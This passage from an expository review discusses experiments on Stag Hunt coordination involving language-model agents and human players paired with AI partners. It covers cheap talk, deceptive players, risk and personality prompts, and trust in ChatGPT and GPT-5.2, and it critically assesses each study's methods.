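The agents depend much more on talk in a game where everyone must join in. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a four-player hunt in which stag paid 10 if all four chose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always paid 3. Stag is worth playing if the chance that all three others join is at least 30%, so each must be about 67% likely to join if they decide independently. If the other three decided by coin toss, they would all join only one time in eight, and stag would pay 1.25 on average, well below the 3 from hare.

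Each player broadcast one word of cheap talk before choosing. El Mir and colleagues cite earlier work on the same game in which this message raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In their own baseline, Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played 20 games of five rounds together. All four hunted stag in 77% of the rounds, and individual players chose it 89% of the time. So models that gave up on stag without talk mostly hunted it once they could say a single word, much as people did in Cooper and colleagues' experiment.

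The researchers then had one player always announce "stag" but hunt hare. The group needed that player to catch a stag, so it could never succeed. The others still hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, but only 43% in the second and between 27% and 43% after that. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to stag at least once. Players that switched for good earned 2.42 points a round, and the others earned 0.45.

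El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types that hold across groups, but their results for GPT-4o suggest otherwise. In two sets of four-player games, it settled permanently on hare, sometimes from the first round, in all 27 games in which it was not the deceiver. In groups of five and six, it did so in only 10 of 27. The larger groups also contained different partners, so it isn't clear whether group size or the change of partners made the difference.

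In another set of games, nobody was deceptive, but players saw only some of the messages. In a "ring", each player saw the messages of two neighbours. In a "star", one central player saw everyone's messages and the others saw only that player's. El Mir and colleagues told the players about this restriction in some games but not in others.

| Messages visible | All four hunted stag, restriction explained | All four hunted stag, restriction not mentioned |
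|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| The centre's only | 0% | 80% |

Players in the ring received the same messages in both columns, so missing messages can't explain the drop to 5%. El Mir and colleagues suspect that telling players about the restriction leads them to reason about what the unseen players might intend. If so, a sentence in the prompt created strategic uncertainty. But the prompts in the right-hand column also left out the number of players. That may matter on its own, because success was much less common in the left-hand column even in the top row, where players could see every message.

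### Ten copies that all hunt stag

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, put ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a hunt where catching the stag again required every player. The copies could not send messages. Each received its own past choices and a summary of how the group had done in the previous round, and in some conditions it also received the choices of particular other copies. The researchers ran 12 games of 20 rounds under each condition.

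The copies settled on hunting stag together in nearly every condition. This would be remarkable for a group of people, since large groups in the minimum-effort game quickly fell to the lowest effort. Even when a hare is worth only half a share of the stag, hunting stag is the better choice only if each of the nine others is at least 93% likely to join, assuming they decide independently.

But copies of one model with the same prompt don't decide independently in the way that ten strangers do, because whatever makes one copy choose stag makes the rest choose it too. If this model picks stag 99% of the time when it reads the opening instructions, all nine others will pick it 91% of the time. The result shows that a uniform group can solve a unanimity problem, but it gives little evidence about how a mixed group would do. Ilami and Heydari use the hunt as a control, because groups succeeded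 so often that extra information could hardly help, and they present their findings as results about one model.

### Should a model expect its copy to agree?

A model might also recognise its partner as a copy of itself and reason from that. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. The models' apparent special treatment of copies depended on whether the partner's choices were likely to match their own. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs.

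In a Stag Hunt, stag can be the better choice for a model that expects its partner to choose as it does. Suppose the model thinks the two choices will match with probability c. In Affonso's standard hunt, the average payoff is then 4c for stag and 2c + 3(1 − c) for hare, so stag is better if c is above 0.6. If joint stag yields 1000, hare always yields 800 and stag alone yields 0, c must be above 0.8. If a match is certain, the only possible outcomes are joint stag and joint hare, and joint stag has the higher payoff.

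This reasoning treats the model's own choice as evidence of what the partner will do. A player who instead takes the partner's choice as fixed and looks for the best reply to it gets less help from the correlation. Two perfect copies will always make the same choice, but that choice could be stag or hare, so such a player still needs some other reason to expect stag.

A model's high scores with copies of itself also may not predict how it will do in mixed groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a different game, in which group members contribute towards a shared target and risk a loss if they miss it. At moderate and high risk, groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the best collective outcome. In mixed groups, Qwen3-235B contributed the least relative to its partners. When the researchers simulated selection within a single group, favouring models that earned more than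 others in the group, Qwen3-235B did best and the groups reached the target less often. This game includes a temptation to let others contribute, which the Stag Hunt lacks, but the same caution applies to models tested in the Stag Hunt only with copies of themselves.

### Telling a model to be risk-averse

Prompts can change choices directly. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B a series of positions on a five-by-five grid with two hunters, one stag and two hares. The prompt named the stag hunt and gave each hunter's distance from the stag and from the nearest hare. A shared stag was worth 5 points and a hare 1. The models had to answer only "Stag" or "Hare".

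The prompt didn't say what a lone stag hunter would get. If they get nothing, the belief threshold is 0.2 and stag is risk-dominant, at least if distance is ignored. The paper's formula instead gives the 1 point to a lone stag hunter and nothing to a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag, which looks like a mistake. With no instruction about risk, Llama chose stag in 74 of 156 answers and Mixtral in 55 of 150. Both models chose hare more often when the prompt included "You are risk averse", and stag more often when it said "risk seeking" instead.

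So a short instruction can steer these models, but the result doesn't show what the instruction changed. It may have made the model value a guaranteed point more, or made it less confident that the other hunter would choose stag. The model may also have associated the instruction's wording with hare, since texts about the game routinely describe hare as the safe choice. Justus and Baber measure risk attitude by subtracting the number of stag choices from the number of hare choices and dividing by the total. This index counts every hare choice as risk-averse, whatever the model expected its partner to do.

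At these payoffs, a player would hunt hare only if they were very risk-averse or thought their partner was unlikely to hunt stag. If a player values x points at xᵃ, as in the earlier discussion of human risk attitudes, hare beats a 50% chance of a shared stag only when a is below 0.43. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues estimated that a averages 0.63 among students. A player with that value would hunt stag with any partner who was at least 36% likely to join.

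Justus and Baber also had the models steer a hunter around the grid one step at a time, while a script controlled the other hunter. They write in one place that the script went for hare 70% of the time, and in another that it preferred the stag. The models often headed for the stag, which the researchers call risk-seeking. But even against a partner who hunts stag only 30% of the time, stag averages 1.5 points and hare 1, so a player who cares only about average points would also go for the stag.

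A better test would be to tell the model that its partner hunts stag 10% of the time, then 20%, and so on, and record where the model switches from hare to stag, which would measure its threshold directly. Researchers could also run the same series with a lottery in place of the partner and, in a separate version, ask the model what it expects an unknown partner to do. Together, these tests would show whether "risk averse" affects the threshold, the expectation or both.

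An instruction to be rational is even harder to interpret. MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports in its summary of the study by Za and colleagues that model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions of this kind. In the Stag Hunt, neither response would necessarily be a mistake, because stag and hare can each be rational, depending on what a player expects the other to do.

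### Assigned personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) assigned each copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, one of the 16 personality types from the popular Myers-Briggs questionnaire. For example, the prompt for one type describes an agent that relies on rational analysis and is "rarely swayed by emotions". Agents of every type played a repeated Stag Hunt with agents of every other type. Two stag hunters earned 5 each, a hare hunter earned 3 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter, and a lone stag hunter earned nothing. The belief threshold for hunting stag is one third, so payoff dominance and risk dominance both select stag.

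The agents nevertheless hunted stag only 52.7% of the time. Against partners who hunt stag that often, stag averages about 2.6 points a round and hare about 2.1, so many agents made the worse choice. That rate and the average earnings Qiu reports imply that both partners hunted stag in roughly 32% of rounds, both hunted hare in 27%, and one hunted stag alone in the remaining 40% or so. People playing games with a basin this large usually do much better after some practice.

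Types that the system classes as "Feeling" hunted stag significantly more often than "Thinking" types, and they also earned more. In Qiu's Prisoner's Dilemma, Feeling types cooperated 76% of the time and Thinking types 22%, but the Thinking types earned more. The personalities therefore shifted choices in the same direction in both games, but whether that shift was profitable depended on the payoffs.

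The payoffs seem to have had little influence on the agents' choices overall. Agents cooperated 49.0% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more, and 52.7% in the Stag Hunt. In a third game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner, the rate was 52.8%. When Qiu removed all information about personality from the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell to 7%. The assigned personality seems to have determined this model's choices almost regardless of the game. Larger models may weigh the payoffs more heavily, so a "Feeling" prompt may not have the same effect on them.

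### A familiar game with nothing at stake

A model may recognise the Stag Hunt and recall what people have written about it. Many of those texts present stag as the cooperative ideal and explain why players should trust each other. Justus and Baber named the game in the prompt, and the players in El Mir and colleagues' experiment chose between "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare". Affonso's prompts used neutral letters, which remove the most obvious clue. But a payoff table of 4, 3, 2 and 0 is common in textbooks, so unusual numbers would further reduce the chance of recognition.

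Researchers can also test what a model responds to by changing the story while keeping the payoffs the same. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment that did this for several games, in which a model might play the Stag Hunt with the leader of a foreign country or a Prisoner's Dilemma with a friend. Affonso also planned to vary the story, along with the stated goal and the personality, but did not run those conditions at scale, so it is uncertain how much the published differences between models depend on one style of prompt.

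The stakes also differ. In most of the laboratory experiments, people took home money that depended on their choices, and reward shapes a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour. A language model can't spend the points in these prompts, and they do not retrain it. A model that chooses stag may be trying to maximise its points because the prompt describes a game, aiming for the best total for both players, or giving the answer a considerate person would give. Choices in real deployments could differ in either direction. For example, an agent handling a user's money may have instructions to protect it.

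Repeating a trial many times does less to settle such questions with models than with people because, as Cera Palatsi and colleagues point out, each model is in effect a single subject. A thousand answers from one model give a precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt, but don't show what the next version would do. The problem is greatest at a temperature of 0, which El Mir and colleagues and Justus and Baber used. At that setting, a model picks its most likely next word each time, so repeated answers to the same prompt are nearly identical.

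New versions of a model can behave very differently from older ones. In Affonso's cooperation games, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The one experiment here that varies the basin systematically used models with seven or eight billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading models. All the models in these Stag Hunts came out by the spring of 2026, and none of the experiments tests how the strongest models of late 2026 choose between stag and hare.

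## How people act when the partner is an AI

A person playing with an AI faces the same payoff table as someone playing with another person, but may choose differently. They may expect the AI to hunt stag more or less often than a person would, and they may care less about its payoff, especially if the AI has no use for points.

Either change can matter in the game that Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, gave to people online:

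| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays stag** | 8 | 1 |
| **Player plays hare** | 5 | 4 |

Both deviation losses are 3, so the belief threshold is one half and neither action is risk-dominant. Caring about the partner lowers the threshold, as it does for prosocial learning agents. It falls to one third for a player who weights their own points at three quarters and the partner's at one quarter.

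### When ChatGPT chose for the other player

In each pair, one of the two players had support from ChatGPT. In some treatments, ChatGPT took over that player's decision half the time, at random. In others, the player could hand the decision over. The supported player kept the points either way, so the other player's choice always affected a person's earnings. Dvorak and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers in advance from the 30 January 2023 version, using the same instructions that people received.

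The main experiment had 2,905 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. They were fairly representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender and education. They played five games without feedback, and each pair received the payoffs from one randomly selected interaction. In four of the six treatments, the unsupported player made two choices, one that applied if a human decided for the other side and one that applied if ChatGPT did.

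People chose stag 76% of the time when a human made the partner's choice and 70% when ChatGPT made it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), reports 77% for human choices and estimates that the drop with ChatGPT lowers payoffs in this game by 7.4%.

That estimate leaves out ChatGPT's own choices. The researchers matched people's choices with one another and compared what people would earn if everyone chose as they did for a human partner with what they would earn if everyone chose as they did for ChatGPT. ChatGPT always hunted stag, so a person who hunted hare with it earned 5 points instead of 8. A person who hunts stag 70% of the time with ChatGPT still averages 7.1 points, compared with about 5.9 in a pair of humans who each hunt it 76% of the time. The player ChatGPT stands in for also averages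 about 5.9. The chatbot therefore raised average payoffs, but it would have raised them more if people had been less wary.

### Less trust, less concern, or both

Participants rated how trustworthy and cooperative they thought each kind of partner was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The AI averaged 2.08 and humans 2.25. Participants' concern for equality was also lower with the AI (2.99) than with a human (3.26). These ratings, which participants gave only after choosing, aren't estimates of the chance that the partner will hunt stag, so we can't compare them with the threshold of one half.

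Two of the other games are more informative. In one, both players picked a planet from a list of five and got 5 points each if they matched and 2 each if they didn't. The share who picked the most popular planet fell from 69% with a human partner to 60% with ChatGPT. Both players always get the same payoff in this game, so caring less about the partner gives no reason to pick a different planet, and people must have been less sure what ChatGPT would pick.

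In the other, a trust game, people decided how many of 6 points to return to a partner who had trusted them. They returned 2.55 on average when a human had decided to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. They no longer had to predict what the partner would do, so the drop suggests that they cared less about the person behind the chatbot, or felt that they owed that person less. The experiment therefore involved both motives, and either could explain the six-point gap in the Stag Hunt.

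In the remaining treatments, people didn't know whether their partner had delegated the decision to ChatGPT. They chose much as they did with a human partner, even though they expected others to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues found this surprising, but in the Stag Hunt any difference would have been small. Only 28% of players secretly delegated that decision. If people had mixed their stag rates with human and AI partners in that proportion, they would have hunted stag about 74% of the time instead of 76%.

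The result is mainly evidence of how people saw an early chatbot in a single encounter. Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, and those who had were no less wary across the five games. But no one had a chance to learn that the chatbot always hunted stag. Asking for the two choices side by side may also have encouraged participants to make them different.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, give more weight to how much people care about their partner. Across nine experiments, people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, yet cooperated less with them. They held back only when it served their own interests, and they felt no guilt about exploiting an AI. Lower concern for an AI partner should, by itself, make little difference in a Stag Hunt, because a player who expects the partner to hunt stag gains nothing by hunting hare. The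 gap that Dvorak and colleagues found therefore suggests that doubt about what the partner will do can matter as well.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States, in a trust game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. The American participants cooperated less with an AI than with a human, while the Japanese participants treated the two alike.

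### One conversation with GPT-5.2

More recently, Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people in two British laboratories each play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, either with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with another person. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player earned 30 points in a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. People knew when their partner was an AI.

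| Partner and chance to talk | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single chat produced nearly all of the increase in cooperation. When people could talk to their partner, they cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with another person. Their cooperation was about eight points higher with the AI, but the difference was only borderline significant and was unclear by the last three games.

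Without any chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while people did so in only 50% to 65%. When cooperation broke down in those games, the person almost always defected first. People seem to have learned from chatting with GPT-5.2 that it would cooperate, which it already did without chat.

This is compatible with the result with the early ChatGPT, because those participants couldn't talk to it. Anwar and Georgalos didn't test pairs of people without chat, so their experiment can't show whether people would cooperate less with a silent GPT-5.2 than with a silent human. The size of the effect of chat is also slightly uncertain, because the games with GPT-5.2 but no chat took place in Birmingham and those with chat in Lancaster, though the students and procedures were similar.

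### How far the result carries over to a hunt

With the two strategies from Skyrms's example, always defecting or cooperating until the partner defects, this repeated game is also a Stag Hunt. A game lasts five rounds on average, which gives these expected totals:

| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates conditionally** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

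The belief threshold is 17/(45 + 17), or about 27%, so conditional cooperation is risk-dominant. A player needs much less confidence in the partner here than in the hunt with ChatGPT, where the threshold is 50%, or the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, where it is 80%. A chat that makes people moderately confident in their partner might be enough for them to cooperate in the repeated game but not in a riskier hunt.

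The effect of communication on beliefs should carry over to the Stag Hunt. In a one-shot game, a player who believes an AI's promise to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, even without future rounds to enforce cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Niszczota and colleagues in which talking to a language model also raised cooperation in one-shot games.

It is less certain whether people would believe the promise. In the repeated game, they can check whether the AI has kept its word and stop cooperating in later rounds if it hasn't. They can do neither in a single hunt. Aumann's objection also applies to a hunt like Dvorak and colleagues', because a hare hunter there gets 5 if the partner hunts stag and only 4 otherwise, and so has a reason to promise stag falsely. An experiment could test how people respond by varying the threshold and the incentive to mislead, with human and AI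 partners and with and without chat.

### Reading a computer partner's moves

People can also learn what a partner intends by watching it. In *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008), six people hunted on a grid with a computer partner. A hare stayed still and was worth 10 points to whoever caught it. The stag ran away, and each hunter got 20 points if they closed in on it from both sides. Hunters lost a point for every move, and the round ended with the first catch, so a hunter who chased the stag while the partner caught a hare got nothing.

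Each person played 40 rounds, alternating between two computer partners in blocks of ten. One partner went for a hare unless both hunters were already near the stag. The other chased the stag even when a hare was close by. Because the stag and the hunters moved in turn, a player could see which way the partner was heading before committing to either animal.

Yoshida and colleagues modelled the players' reasoning in levels. A level-one hunter assumes that everyone else moves at random, so the stag looks hard to catch and a hare looks better. A level-two hunter plans around a level-one partner, a level-three hunter around a level-two partner, and so on. Hunters at higher levels go for the stag more readily, and those at the top levels do so even when their partner is far from it.

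The researchers then compared a model in which players stick to one level with a model in which they keep revising their estimate of the partner's level and play one level above it. The second model fitted the six people's moves better. The people also changed strategy when the partner did, which helps to separate beliefs from concern for the partner. A hunter who simply values the partner's points may behave like a sophisticated one, but has no need to adjust in this way. The sample is tiny, though, and the model doesn't imply that anyone consciously worked through the levels.

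*Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* describes a version in which people played with a computer during a brain scan, and the researchers used the players' moves to estimate how sophisticated the players thought the computer was at each point. An AI that moves visibly towards the stag may reassure a human partner without saying anything. ChatGPT could not do this in the one-shot game.

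### Models with no people in them

*Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021) combines this kind of layered reasoning with prospect theory, in which people judging gambles compare each result with a reference point, give losses more weight than gains and misjudge probabilities. The study is purely theoretical. In its Stag Hunt, hunting stag together gives a payoff of 5, hunting stag alone gives −1 and hunting hare always gives 1, so the threshold is one third and stag is risk-dominant.

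Ferreira and colleagues conclude that human biases about risk can help people coordinate. Their evidence for the one-shot game is that some biases raise the probability of stag in the mixed equilibrium. But that probability is also the belief threshold, which is how confident a player must be that their partner will hunt stag before doing the same is worthwhile. If losses count double and probabilities are left undistorted, it rises from 33% to 43%. Players who randomised at that rate would hunt stag more often, but players who choose a best reply would need more confidence in their partner, which makes stag harder to reach.

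Extra levels of reasoning don't help in a one-shot Stag Hunt if the lowest level picks each action with equal probability. The next level then plays the risk-dominant action, and every higher level makes the same choice. Extra reasoning can change the result when the game is played on a grid, where the partner's moves provide new information.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) also uses simulated human players. Its AI player is a program that learns the value of each action by trial and error. In its Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag together get 3 each, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hare hunter gets 2 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if the other player also hunts hare. These payoffs give a threshold of one half.

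One type of simulated human knows the payoffs and chooses as though its partner will make the best reply, which is the strong Stackelberg reasoning that Pulford and colleagues defend. It therefore compares a payoff of 3 for stag with 1 for hare and always hunts stag, so the result follows from the assumption. The other type learns from experience and uses prospect theory to evaluate what it has learned.

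When the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, two AI learners settled on hare, while most pairings with a simulated human settled on stag. A simulated human learner paired with an AI still settled on hare under one of the three rules for setting the reference point. These results do not show that human attitudes to loss led the pairs to stag. In the pairing where prospect theory mattered most, it changed the preferred action only about 0.4% of the time. The two kinds of learner also differ in other ways. For example, the simulated human, unlike the AI, tracks how often its partner plays each action.
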